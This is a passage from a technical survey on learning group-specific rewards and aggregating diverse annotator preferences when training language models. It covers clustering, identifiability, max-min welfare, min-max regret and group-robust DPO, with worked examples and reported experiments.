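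Chakraborty and colleagues tested their version on 60 training annotators, 30 from each of two groups, all simulated by GPT-4. After the fourth iteration every annotator was in the right cluster, and they report similar results for all three pairs of groups they tried. The test was easy because the algorithm was given the correct number of groups, the groups were equal in size, and GPT-4 followed each group's preference instructions, whereas real annotators in the same group still differ from one another.

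Chidambaram and colleagues simulated 1,500 annotators from polling data for four countries and gave each 32 questions. They compared three training methods by how often the trained policy predicted held-out choices. For methods that produce several policies, they scored each country using the policy that fit it best.

| Training | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries known | 70.3% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 77.9% |
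| Groups inferred | 71.0% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 76.7% |
| Pooled | 68.1% | 73.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% |

Inferred groups do about as well as known countries, but pooling is only one point behind known countries on average, so there was little for the clustering to recover. The inferred groups produce larger reward margins between chosen and rejected answers than the known countries do, which Chidambaram and colleagues take as a hint of structure within countries. But margins also grow when a model becomes more confident in the same predictions, and accuracy did not improve.

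Expectation-maximization can settle on a poor solution depending on where it starts, so Chidambaram and colleagues start it from a simpler clustering. They tune $K$ and concede that real preferences probably lie on a continuum rather than in $K$ separate types.

### Why one comparison per annotator is not enough

Learning separate rewards this way requires several choices from each person. If 100 annotators don't care which reply the grieving user gets, and each compares the pair once, 50 might pick the spiritual reply by chance. Hard assignment with two groups will put those 50 in one cluster and the rest in the other. Each cluster is then unanimous, so refitting drives the two rewards far apart, and the algorithm ends with two strongly opposed groups even though none of the annotators had a preference.

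Soft assignment doesn't solve the problem, because the data fit both explanations equally well, as with the two populations behind the 55% win rate above. Chidambaram and colleagues prove this for a population in which half the annotators have a reward gap of $\Delta$ and the other half have the opposite gap. The first response wins 50% of comparisons whatever $\Delta$ is, so the data can't distinguish strong opposing views from indifference, however many annotators take part.

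A second comparison from each annotator can distinguish indifference from an even split between opposing preferences. Suppose everyone chooses between a spiritual and a secular reply on two similar prompts. If all annotators are indifferent, 50% will choose the same kind of reply both times. If half have a reward gap of 2 and half have a gap of −2, 79% will. Both populations choose the spiritual reply 50% of the time overall, so only the correlation between each annotator's two choices distinguishes them.

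Shirali and colleagues use such pairs to estimate how much people disagree. Let $P$ be the share who choose the first response, $J$ the probability that a random annotator would choose it twice in independent comparisons, and $\bar\Delta$ the average reward gap. Their estimate of the variance of the gap across people is

$$V = \frac{J-P^2}{\sigma'(\bar\Delta)^2}$$

They add this variance to the DPO loss as a correction, which moves the trained policy towards average welfare without fitting any group rewards. In a simulation with 40 possible responses and three equally common types, plain DPO favoured the middle of the range, while the corrected version favoured the same two regions as the policy that maximizes average welfare. But the estimate is rough when people disagree strongly. For gaps of 2 and −2, it gives 2.3, while the true variance is 4. When the average gap is zero, the estimate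 can never exceed 4, no matter how far apart people are.

Ge and colleagues prove a much stronger result under stronger assumptions. They represent each person by a vector $\theta$ of length 1 and each prompt-response pair by a vector $\phi$, and take the person's reward to be the inner product $\theta\cdot\phi$. They also assume that, for any direction, the developer can find a prompt with two responses whose vectors differ in exactly that direction. Two comparisons per person are then enough to determine the distribution of $\theta$, including how many people hold each combination of preferences. The number of people needed grows only polynomially with the dimension of the vectors and the desired accuracy. One comparison per person is enough if people answer only when their preference is strong.

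Under the same assumptions, one comparison per person is already enough to maximize average welfare. This is consistent with the proof by Shirali and colleagues that no algorithm can do so from anonymous comparisons, because their counterexample mixes a few people with very strong preferences into an indifferent crowd. Fixing the length of $\theta$ at 1 rules out such a mixture, since everyone then cares equally strongly overall and nobody is indifferent to everything.

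### Three-way choices

A developer can offer each person three responses and ask for the best, instead of asking two questions. In the example of the grieving user, the third response could be a reply that mentions both faith and time. Suppose half the annotators have rewards of 2, 0 and −2 for the spiritual, mixed and secular replies, and the other half have the reverse. Every pairwise comparison then splits 50–50, just as it would if everyone were indifferent. But when annotators choose among all three, only 12% pick the mixed reply, whereas a third would if everyone were indifferent.

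Chidambaram and colleagues restate a 2012 theorem from econometrics, by Jeremy Fox and co-authors, that makes this general. If each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, one choice from three or more responses per person identifies the distribution of weights across the population. There are three further conditions:

- Extreme weights must be rare enough for the distribution's averages, variances and higher moments to determine it.
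- The features of the responses must vary freely over some region around zero.
- What a person sees must not depend on that person's preferences.

The last condition would fail if annotators wrote their own prompts and religious people asked more about religion.

The alternative is to learn each person's weights from that person's pairwise choices alone. This requires at least as many sufficiently different comparisons from each person as there are weights, which is impractical for a reward model with thousands of features.

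To test the theorem, Chidambaram and colleagues simulated three personalities, two of them exact opposites, choosing among short descriptive phrases. Each simulated person made one choice. For the opposed pair, expectation-maximization reached accuracies of 52% and 55% with two-way choices and 58% for both with three-way choices. The third option improved accuracy for this pair, as theory predicts, but left most of the gap to models trained on plentiful data with known labels, which reached 76% and 77%. For the third personality, three-way choices did slightly worse than two-way ones, at 63% against 65%.

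Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model. They treat people's rewards for $n$ items as draws from a multivariate normal distribution with means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$. The covariances carry the information about groups, since they record whether people who like one item tend to like another. In this model,

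$$P(i\succ j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(X_i-X_j)}}\right)$$

where $X_i$ is a random person's reward for item $i$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If all the means are equal, every pair splits 50–50 whatever the covariances are. Best-of-three choices determine both $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, up to a common shift and scale, provided the covariances are not degenerate.

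Estimating them from limited data also requires every ordering of any three items to have probability at least $\gamma$. The number of choices needed grows roughly as $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ for an error of $\varepsilon$, which is close to the best possible. But the bound also contains a factor of $\gamma^{-24}$. Three items have six orderings, so $\gamma$ is at most 1/6 and this factor is at least $4.7\times10^{18}$. The theorem therefore shows how the amount of data needed grows, but doesn't give a practical sample size.

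Cherapanamjeri and colleagues then tested whether a model could predict a person's choice between two items from the same person's ranking of four others. On simulated data with equal means and strong correlations, a model trained on pairs was 50% accurate, while one trained on best-of-three choices was 79% accurate. On real data about sushi, jokes and films, the best-of-three model beat a version of Bradley–Terry that ignores correlations by at most two percentage points, and usually not at all. Differences in overall popularity explain most choices in those datasets. The correlations matter more for choosing a set of options. For a menu of two kinds of sushi, the model without correlations picks two kinds of tuna, while the best-of-three model picks tuna and sea urchin, because people who love tuna tend to dislike sea urchin and others love it.

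### What perfect labels leave undetermined

Even with every annotator's group known and unlimited comparisons, two features of the group rewards can't be determined. One is the zero point, since adding a constant to all of a group's rewards changes none of its choices. In the grieving user example, the policy gives the spiritual reply with probability $p$, and the two groups' average rewards are $2p$ and $1-p$. Without a KL penalty, a max-min developer would choose $p=1/3$, where these averages are equal. Adding 1 to both of the second group's rewards changes its average to $2-p$ and the max-min choice to $p=2/3$, and no further comparisons could show which choice is right.

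Shirali and colleagues prove that this problem affects nearly every way of combining groups. Under mild conditions, the only rules that rank responses identically for all group rewards that fit the data are weighted sums plus a constant. That rules out both max-min and Nash welfare, which multiplies people's rewards together. Anyone using such a rule has to set the zero point of each group's reward by convention, for instance by measuring the reward relative to the reference policy or to the policy that would be best for that group alone. Each convention reflects the developer's view of what a group can fairly expect.

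The scale of each group's reward is also left open. The distortion results used a single parameter $\eta$ for how reliably people's choices follow their rewards, but groups may differ in this. If group $g$ has true reward $u_g$ and consistency $\eta_g$, the comparisons determine only the product $\eta_g u_g$, so a group with mild preferences and careful annotators looks the same as one with strong preferences and careless annotators. Suppose the first group prefers the spiritual reply by 2, but its annotators are tired and click at random half the time. They pick it 69% of the time instead of 88%, and the fitted gap falls to 0.8.

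Differences in how consistently annotators choose can therefore also change the ranking of replies by average welfare, although the choice of zero point cannot. With equal weights and accurate rewards, the spiritual reply wins by 2 to 1. With the tired annotators, it loses by 0.8 to 1, even though nobody's preferences have changed. The theorem about weighted sums does not cover this case because it assumes that all types turn rewards into choices in the same way.

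Richer questions also don't determine the zero or the scale of each person's rewards. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues note that adding the same random amount to all of a person's rewards leaves every choice unchanged, and they set the overall scale by convention. Ge and colleagues show that two comparisons per person are enough to optimize objectives that penalize inequality, such as average reward minus a multiple of its standard deviation across people. But rewards are comparable across people in their model because they assume that every $\theta$ has length 1. Response times might help, since Halpern and colleagues report that they carry some information about how strongly people feel, but a developer would still have to tell whether a quick answer reflects strong feelings or fast reading.

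### The cost of splitting the data

Each additional group leaves fewer comparisons for fitting each reward. Suppose 400 annotators compare one pair of responses and are close to evenly divided. The standard error of the fitted reward gap is then about 0.1. Splitting them into ten equal groups raises it to about 0.32 for each group. A separate fit then has lower expected squared error than the pooled fit only for groups whose true gap differs from the overall gap by more than 0.3. Adding groups also never worsens the fit to the training choices, so a developer has to choose the number of groups, $K$, using held-out comparisons.

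There is a computing cost as well, and Shirali and colleagues looked for a way round it when the aim is average welfare. Suppose one member of every group labels each pair, and write $\Delta_g$ for group $g$'s reward gap. Under Bradley–Terry,

$$\frac{P(\text{all choose } y_1)}{P(\text{all choose } y_2)} = \prod_g e^{\Delta_g} = \exp\Big(\sum_g\Delta_g\Big)$$

so the unanimous pairs alone reveal the average gap, and a DPO-style loss on them leads to the right policy without any reward models. Unfortunately, this wastes most of the data. The two groups in the grieving user example would agree only 32% of the time. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss of this kind that finds the right policy must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. Separate reward models use all the comparisons. The developer can average them, relabel the data with the result and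 then run DPO, but has to train and store one model per group.

A cheaper approach is to share most parameters and let only a few vary. Halpern and colleagues survey methods that do this for individuals as well as groups. One family writes each annotator's reward as a mixture of common components,

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\lambda_{ik}\,b_k(x,y)$$

where everyone's data train the components $b_k$ and only the weights $\lambda_{ik}$ belong to annotator $i$. With ten components, a new annotator adds ten numbers to estimate, which may take only a handful of comparisons. Hard clustering is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Other methods attach a short learned description of the user, or a small set of extra parameters, to a shared model. The saving depends on people's tastes really being combinations of a few common ones. If only a few annotators hold some preference,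 the components may not include it, and a milder version of the pooling problem returns.

The remaining option is to choose more carefully which comparisons people label. *Who Should We Listen to More?* starts with AI guesses about each person's choices, based on a profile, and replaces some of them with that person's actual labels. The method repeatedly picks the comparison with the largest estimated benefit, giving extra weight to people whose choices the AI guesses poorly and to a group the developer chooses to favour. Real labels for 20% of the comparisons closed 75–86% of the gap in predictive quality between policies trained only on AI guesses and policies trained only on true labels. The profiles and "true" choices were synthetic, so the saving in labels could be larger or smaller with human annotators.

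## Raising the reward of the worst-off group

Learning a reward for each group does not settle how one policy should answer everyone. Chakraborty and colleagues choose the policy under which the worst-off group does best:

$$\pi_{\text{MM}} \in \arg\max_{\pi}\;\Big\{\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_g(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\}$$

The KL penalty is the same for every group, so only the rewards determine which group is worst off. Group weights don't appear in the formula, so a group with 1% of the annotators counts as much as one with 99%.

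The rule comes from social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Chakraborty and colleagues cite the egalitarian principle in Amartya Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*, under which society should make its worst-off individual as well off as possible. Halpern and colleagues illustrate the intuition with two responses. One gives everybody a reward of 2, while the other gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The average rewards are equal, but an egalitarian prefers the first response.

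Sen's principle is about individuals, whereas the max-min objective compares group averages. A group can have a high average reward while some of its members get very little, and the objective protects those members only if the developer puts them in a separate group.

### The algorithm

Training begins with the group rewards, which the developer learns by expectation-maximization if the groups are unknown. It then repeats two steps:

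1. Estimate each group's average reward under the current policy and find the group with the lowest.
2. Update the policy with Proximal Policy Optimization to raise that group's reward, minus the KL penalty.

In the grieving user example, a policy that gives the spiritual reply with probability $p$ yields an average reward of $2p$ for the first group and $1-p$ for the second. If training starts at $p = 1/2$ and we ignore the penalty, the second group is worse off, with 0.5 against 1, so the update makes the secular reply more common. Once $p$ falls below 1/3, the first group is worse off and the next update raises $p$ again. $p$ then stays near 1/3, where each group gets 2/3. This works only if the updates are small. A developer who trained fully on one group's reward before checking again which group was worse off would send $p$ back and forth between 0 and 1.

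Chakraborty and colleagues don't prove how close this procedure gets to the best policy with limited data. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, offer such a guarantee for a variant of the method, but their proof relies on a lemma that is false as stated. According to the lemma, the worst-off group is always the one whose own best policy is the most spread out, as measured by entropy. But adding a constant to one group's rewards can change which group is worst off without changing any group's best policy.

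### Why the best policy can be a mixture

Without a KL penalty, a developer who maximizes average welfare never needs to mix responses. A mixture's average welfare is a weighted average of the welfare its responses give, so the best single response does at least as well. Mixing can, however, raise the reward of the worst-off group. Always giving the spiritual reply leaves the second group with 0, and always giving the secular one leaves the first group with 0, but mixing them with $p=1/3$ gives both groups 2/3. Mixing is unnecessary if a good compromise exists. If a reply that mentioned both faith and time gave each group 0.8, the policy that maximizes the worst-off group's reward would always use it.

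Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, show what the optimum looks like when there is a penalty. By a minimax theorem, the max-min problem has the same value as a weighted sum with the least favourable weights:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{g}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_g]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\} \;=\; \min_{\lambda}\max_{\pi}\Big\{\sum_g\lambda_g\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_g]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\}$$

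The weights $\lambda_g$ are non-negative and sum to one. For fixed weights, the inner problem is ordinary training on a single reward, so the closed-form solution applies. The max-min policy is therefore a blend of the policies $\pi_g^*$ that would be best for each group alone:

$$\pi_{\text{MM}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\prod_g \pi_g^*(y\mid x)^{\lambda_g}$$

In the example, with $\beta=0.1$ and a reference policy that gives both replies equally often, the weights are about 0.31 for the first group and 0.69 for the second. The combined reward is then 0.07 higher for the secular reply, which makes it twice as common as the spiritual one.

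The same weights apply to every prompt, because the objective averages each group's reward over all prompts before it takes the minimum. A group's losses on some prompts can therefore be offset by gains on others. Suppose half of the prompts resemble the grieving user's, and on the other half the second group has the stronger preference by the same margin. Mixing the replies on every prompt gives both groups an average reward of 2/3. Giving each group its favourite reply on the prompts it cares about more raises both averages to 1, but a secular user who only asks about grief would get the spiritual reply every time.

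### What the experiments found

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method on film reviews with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They constructed comparisons for two artificial groups. The majority supplied 80% of the comparisons and preferred whichever review a classifier scored as more positive, while the minority preferred the shorter one. The results, which appear only as plots, show that pooled training produced positive but wordy reviews, while max-min training produced short, positive ones.

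These groups hardly disagree. The majority is indifferent to length and the minority to sentiment, so a short, positive review suits both. An unrestricted pooled reward should also rank such reviews first, because the minority's choices would decide between two equally positive ones. The wordy reviews suggest that a weak signal was lost in training, not that pooling had to favor one group over the other.

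When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated this test with smaller minorities, max-min training brought the two groups to nearly equal scores only once the minority's share reached about 20%. They then changed the groups so that the majority wanted brevity and the minority wanted mostly positive sentiment with some brevity. The minority's average score fell from 0.673 when it supplied 20% of the data to 0.590 when it supplied 1%. Max-min training with the true rewards reached 0.808, so errors in the learned rewards lowered the score even at 20%. The max-min objective does not weight groups by size, but a small group's reward model can still be inaccurate because it is fitted to few comparisons.

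Mukherjee and colleagues propose a remedy in which the group rewards share a layer trained on everyone's data. This raised the minority's score to 0.725 when the minority share was 20% and to 0.687 when it was 1%. On school mathematics problems, the shared layer helped when the minority share was 10% or less, but separate rewards did better at 15% and 20%.

Chakraborty and colleagues' larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open-weight model with seven billion parameters, and three pairs of groups with conflicting preferences. One pair, also used in the accuracy test above, wanted answers for a schoolchild or for a PhD student. Another wanted concise or very informative answers, and the third wanted friendly or unfriendly ones. GPT-4 again simulated all the annotators. It also judged the results by comparing each trained model's answers to 50 prompts with those of the original Tulu2-7B. The table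 shows the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won. The ratios give the number of annotators from the first group in each pair to the number from the second.

| Training | Schoolchild | PhD student | Concise | Informative | Friendly | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| Pooled, 1:1 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
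| Pooled, 2:1 | 57.8 | 44.0 | 55.6 | 51.7 | 55.6 | 48.9 |
| Pooled, 6:1 | 54.8 | 48.0 | 52.1 | 49.4 | 58.1 | 46.7 |
| Pooled, 10:1 | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |

Max-min training raises the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 points over pooled training at 10:1, without lowering the majority's. But the comparison is uneven, because Chakraborty and colleagues learned the group rewards from equal numbers of annotators. Pooled training uses the same mix only in the 1:1 row, where the second group gains 8, 2 and 3 points across the three pairs. With 50 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so the consistent direction of the differences is better evidence than the size of any one of them.

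The win rates are also surprisingly high for groups with opposite wishes. If GPT-4 had judged friendliness alone, an answer friendlier than the base model's would win with one group and lose with the other, so a shared policy's two win rates would add up to about 100%. They add up to 113% for max-min training and 108% for pooled training at 1:1. GPT-4 probably also gave credit for qualities that both groups like, so part of the improvement may not come from how the method divides reward between them. Neither experiment included real demographic groups, so neither shows how large such conflicts are among actual users.

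A later test by Wang and colleagues is less favourable to max-min training. They trained Qwen 2.5-7B to be helpful, harmless and humorous, with a separate reward for each quality. The max-min model's lowest win rate against the reference model was 44.6% with a weak KL penalty and 46.1% with a strong one. Combining three separately trained models with equal weights gave lowest win rates of 44.8% and 50.0%, so equal weighting did at least as well on the weakest quality. However, the rewards represented qualities rather than groups of people, and the max-min model was a baseline for a competing method. GPT judges decided the win rates, and they may not agree with the reward models whose scores the training maximized.

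### The objection that max-min is undefined

Better experiments would not answer a more basic objection, which comes from the theorem about weighted sums by Shirali and colleagues. The argument has four premises:

1. If $r_g$ fits a group's choices, so does $r_g + c_g$, and the constant $c_g$ can be different for each group.
2. A rule for combining groups takes their rewards for a response and returns a single number, $f(r_1(y),\dots,r_K(y))$. It uses no other information.
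3. The result should be the same whatever the constants are, since no comparison could reveal them.
4. The rewards can take any value in some range, and $f$ is continuous or monotone.

Write $\mathbf{r}$ and $\mathbf{r}'$ for the groups' rewards for two responses and $\mathbf{c}$ for the constants. By the third premise, the gap $f(\mathbf{r}'+\mathbf{c})-f(\mathbf{r}+\mathbf{c})$ can't depend on $\mathbf{c}$, so it must be some function $\psi(\mathbf{r}'-\mathbf{r})$. Setting $\mathbf{c}=-\mathbf{r}$ shows that $f(\mathbf{v}) = f(0)+\psi(\mathbf{v})$ for every $\mathbf{v}$. Putting this back into the first equation gives $\psi(\mathbf{r}')-\psi(\mathbf{r})=\psi(\mathbf{r}'-\mathbf{r})$, which means that $\psi$ is additive. An additive function that is continuous or monotone is linear, so

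$$f(\mathbf{r}) = f(0) + \sum_g a_g\,r_g$$

Only weighted sums survive, and a minimum is not a weighted sum.

The proposition requires only that the ranking of responses stay the same, which is slightly too weak for this proof. For instance, the exponential of the average reward gives the same ranking for all constants but isn't a weighted sum. With a KL penalty, though, the trained policy depends on the size of the gaps between responses' scores as well as on their ranking. The proof works if the proposition instead requires the policy to stay the same.

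The argument also uses a function $f$ that scores one response at a time, whereas the max-min objective it is meant to rule out compares the groups' average rewards under a whole policy. In the grieving user example, each reply gives one of the groups 0, so scoring replies by their worst-off group would give every policy the same score. The max-min objective instead prefers $p=1/3$. The argument still extends to policies, because adding a constant to a group's rewards shifts its average reward by the same amount as its reward for a single response. The earlier example, in which adding 1 to the second group's rewards moved $p$ from 1/3 to 2/3, is an instance of this.

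In practice, a defender of max-min can reject either of two premises. They can reject the third by collecting other evidence of how satisfied people are, such as ratings, but the developer would then have to assume that a 7 out of 10 means the same in every group. The more common reply is to reject the second and measure each group's reward from a baseline, which requires looking at other responses as well. Shirali and colleagues note that the Borda score falls outside their proposition for this reason.

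### Measuring from the reference policy

One possible baseline is each group's expected reward under the reference policy. The objective then raises the smallest gain across groups, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r_g]$, and any constant added to a group's reward cancels.

This convention assumes that the reference policy is a fair starting point. If it gives the two replies to the grieving user equally often, the groups' gains are $2p-1$ and $1/2-p$. Whenever one is positive the other is negative, so the max-min choice is $p=1/2$, which leaves the policy unchanged. If the reference policy gives the spiritual reply only 10% of the time, max-min training leaves it at 10%. Max-min training rejects any change that leaves either group worse off than at the starting point, even if the change would correct an imbalance in the original model. Such imbalances are common, judging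 by how rarely the 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested produced responses that leaned towards traditional or religious values.

Wang and colleagues also use the reference policy, but in a different way. They want to stop a group whose rewards are lower than everyone else's for every response from deciding the policy by itself. For each prompt, they subtract

$$\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\exp\big(r_g(x,y)/\beta\big)\Big]$$

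from the group's rewards. This quantity is the highest penalized reward that the group could get from a policy of its own. Subtracting it turns the max-min objective into

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{g}\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_g^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

which is the largest alignment gap of any group. So although the formula contains the reference policy, it measures each group's loss against that group's own best policy. With $\beta=0.1$ and an even-handed reference policy, the grieving user gets the spiritual reply two thirds of the time. When $\beta$ is very large, the subtracted term approaches the group's average reward under the reference policy instead, so the penalty strength also affects which baseline the developer is using.

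### Minimizing the largest regret

Chidambaram and colleagues use each group's own best policy as the baseline explicitly. They define group $g$'s regret as

$$R_g(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_g^*}[r_g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_g]$$

and look for the policy whose largest regret is smallest, again with a KL penalty. In the grieving user example the regrets are close to $2(1-p)$ and $p$ when $\beta$ is small, which also leads to $p=2/3$. The first group's stronger preference now works in its favour. With the original zero points, it worked against that group, because a group that gains more from each spiritual reply needs fewer of them to catch up.

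Min-max regret aggregation needs no reward models. DPO trains one policy per group, and $\beta\log(\pi_g^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ gives that group's reward up to an unknown constant, which cancels in the regret. The direct version of the algorithm repeatedly raises the weight of groups with high regret while training the policy to reduce the weighted total regret. This takes a lot of compute and memory, because the algorithm samples from the policy throughout training and keeps every group's policy in memory.

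The lighter version they tested starts with equal group weights and alternates between two steps. It trains a single policy with DPO for a few batches, weighting each annotator's comparisons by the current weights of the groups the annotator probably belongs to. It then measures each group's regret and multiplies the group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with that regret. The training step still pools choices as DPO does, so this version only approximates the stated objective. Another version skips further training and picks one of the groups' policies at random for each answer, with probabilities found by solving a small zero-sum game.

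Chidambaram and colleagues compared the lighter version with pooled DPO on their two simulated datasets. On the survey data from four countries, the largest regret fell from 3.18 under pooled DPO to 1.73 under the lighter version. Mexico was the worst-off group under both methods, and the other three countries ended with no regret. On the data from simulated personalities, the largest regret fell from 4.14 to 3.44, while another group's regret rose from 1.46 to 1.74. Both results are in the expected direction, but the regrets were calculated from the group policies' implicit rewards, which the method also uses to set its weights, and no annotator judged the final answers.

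Using regret removes the undetermined constants, but it still assumes that a loss of one unit matters equally in every group. If the first group's annotators are tired, as in the earlier example, and their fitted reward gap falls from 2 to 0.8, minimizing the largest regret gives the spiritual reply 44% of the time instead of 67%. Rescaling each group's rewards to run from 0 to 1 gives $p=1/2$ whether or not the annotators are tired, but it assumes that every group has the same amount at stake. That assumption is wrong if one group is mildly annoyed and another is deeply hurt.

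Another drawback is that the baseline depends on which responses are available. Suppose the grieving user example had a third reply, a sermon that gives the first group a reward of 3 and the second group −10. The best policy never uses the sermon, because the second group would lose too much. But the sermon raises the best reward that the first group could have had, so its regret under the other two replies becomes $3-2p$ while the second group's stays at $p$. The largest regret is now smallest at $p=1$, so adding a reply that the model never gives changes the best policy from a mixture to the spiritual reply every time. Maximizing average welfare avoids this problem, which is an advantage of the weighted sums that Shirali and colleagues defend.

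### Small and extreme groups

Max-min training can let a tiny group decide how a model answers everyone, which many people will find hard to accept. If 99% of people belong to the group that prefers the spiritual reply, always giving that reply yields an average reward of 1.98. Max-min training with the original zero points still gives it only a third of the time, which lowers the average to 0.67. The other 1% gain 0.67 each, while the 99% lose 1.33 each.

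An egalitarian can answer that nobody's claim becomes weaker because few others share it. The number of people who benefit from a response doesn't make it better for the person it harms, and when a rule adds up rewards, trivial benefits to many people can outweigh a serious harm to one. This argument is persuasive in the Pell Grant case, where a few students miss information they need so that others can avoid a sentence they find irrelevant. It is much less persuasive when both sides' stakes are similar, as with the grieving user, where the 99% lose more per person than the 1% gain.

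Average welfare depends on how strongly a group objects as well as on the group's size. Suppose most people slightly prefer a response (1 against 0.5) and a minority finds it offensive (−10 against 0.5). A policy that maximizes the average always gives this response if the offended group is less than about 4.5% of the population, and avoids it if the group is larger. With these rewards, a max-min policy never gives it, however few people it offends. A policy that minimizes the largest regret gives it about 4.5% of the time, regardless of the group's size. The methods therefore differ most over groups that are both very small and very strongly opposed, and developers have the least data about these groups.

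The egalitarian answer also depends on what the reward measures. Sen's principle concerns how well off people are, but a group's reward measures only how much it likes the model's responses. A group may score low because the model serves it badly, because its members are hard to please, or because they want something the developer shouldn't provide, and the objective treats these cases alike. Measuring reward from a baseline helps with a group that dislikes everything, since its regret is small. It doesn't help with a group that strongly wants abusive answers, so the developer has to exclude that group's wishes on other grounds.

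The trained policy therefore depends heavily on who counts as a group. Any added group, even a small cluster of careless or malicious annotators, can lower the minimum and determine what the policy is trained to improve. More groups also mean more chances for an estimate to be wrong. If ten groups are equally well off and each estimated average reward has a standard error of 0.3, the lowest estimate will on average be about 0.46 too low, and training will favour whichever group's reward was underestimated the most. A developer can reduce these risks by giving worse-off groups extra weight without giving them absolute priority, and *Projection Optimization* (2025) treats max-min as the limiting case of a family of such rules.

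## Reducing the training loss of the worst-fitted group

Max-min training compares groups by reward, but preference comparisons don't determine the zero point of each group's reward. A developer can instead compare groups by training loss, which measures how poorly the policy predicts each group's choices and can be computed directly from the data. Group-robust preference optimization, introduced by Ramesh and colleagues, gives the most weight in training to whichever group the policy currently fits worst. But a high loss doesn't necessarily mean a low reward, so the group with the highest loss may not be the one the model serves worst.

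### The objective

The developer first adds each annotator's group to the prompt, as a name or just an index, which turns $x$ into $x_g$. Write $\mathcal{L}_g(\pi)$ for the DPO loss on group $g$'s comparisons alone. The objective is to make the largest of these losses as small as possible:

$$\min_\pi\,\max_g\,\mathcal{L}_g(\pi) \;=\; \min_\pi\,\max_{\alpha}\,\sum_g \alpha_g\,\mathcal{L}_g(\pi)$$

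The weights $\alpha_g$ are non-negative and sum to one. The two sides are equal because the weighted sum is largest when the worst-fitted group has all the weight. The right-hand side describes a two-player game, in which one player adjusts the policy to lower the weighted loss and the other shifts weight between groups to raise it.

### The algorithm

Training starts from the reference policy and repeats four steps:

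1. Draw one comparison from the whole dataset. A group with $N_g$ of the $N$ comparisons comes up with probability $N_g/N$.
2. Compute the loss $\ell$ of that comparison under the current policy.
3. Multiply the weight of the comparison's group by $\exp(\eta_\alpha N\ell/N_g)$, where $\eta_\alpha$ is a step size, and rescale all the weights so that they sum to one.
4. Take a DPO gradient step on that comparison, multiplied by $N\alpha_g/N_g$ with the new weight.

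Steps 3 and 4 both correct for group size. Suppose one group supplies 80% of the comparisons and another 20%. The algorithm draws from the larger group four times as often, but each draw from the smaller group counts four times as much. On average, the weights therefore follow each group's mean loss. Without the correction, a large group would gain weight just because the algorithm drew from it more often.

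(Anyone implementing this should note that the paper sometimes prints $\ell$ without its minus sign. Taken literally, the update would then move weight towards the best-fitted group.)

Each update multiplies a group's weight, so the weight depends on all the loss the group has accumulated so far. With a step size of 0.5, as in the simulations of the DPO version, a group whose mean loss stays 0.1 above another's gains about 5% in relative weight per step on average. After 100 steps, it has roughly 150 times the other group's weight. The weights settle only if the losses become equal or one group has nearly all the weight.

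Ramesh and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges for log-linear policies, which covers fine-tuning only the last layer of a language model. They average the parameters over $T$ steps and show that the largest group loss of the resulting policy exceeds the lowest achievable value, in expectation, by at most

$$2\sqrt{\frac{10}{T}\cdot\frac{N}{\min_g N_g}\,\Big(B_\theta^2B_\nabla^2+K B_\ell^2\ln K\Big)}$$

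Here $K$ is the number of groups, and the three constants $B$ limit the size of the parameters, the gradients and the loss. Halving the error takes four times as many steps. A small group also increases the number of steps needed. With two groups, one with 1% of the data, $N/\min_g N_g$ is 100, compared with 2 for equal groups, so the same guarantee takes 50 times as many steps. Drawing every group equally often would replace this factor with $K$, but Ramesh and colleagues chose to sample groups in proportion to their size as the most numerically stable option.

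The theorem doesn't quite cover practical use. It applies to the average of the parameters over the training steps, but the algorithm returns the parameters from the last step. It also requires the loss to be convex in the parameters, which isn't the case when training changes the whole network.

### The version with a squared loss

The same scheme works with other losses. Preference datasets often contain only one choice for each pair of responses, so the winner has won every recorded comparison. DPO can then keep lowering its loss by pushing the reward gap towards infinity, and the KL penalty does little to stop it. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) aims for a fixed gap instead. Its loss for one comparison is

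$$\Big(s_\pi(x_g,y_w)-s_\pi(x_g,y_l)-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

where $s_\pi$ is again the log-ratio between the policy and the reference policy. The group-robust version minimizes the largest group average of this loss.

For log-linear policies, the squared loss also replaces step 4 with an exact formula. Once the group weights are fixed, the best parameters solve a weighted linear regression:

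$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{2\beta}\,(S^\top W S)^{-1}S^\top W\mathbf{1}$$

Each row of $S$ is the difference between the features of a chosen and a rejected response, $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, and $W$ is a diagonal matrix that weights each comparison by $\alpha_g/N_g$. Ramesh and colleagues stress in their conference slides that robustness requires only careful weighting of DPO or IPO, not a new loss function.

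### Why a flexible model makes the worst case redundant

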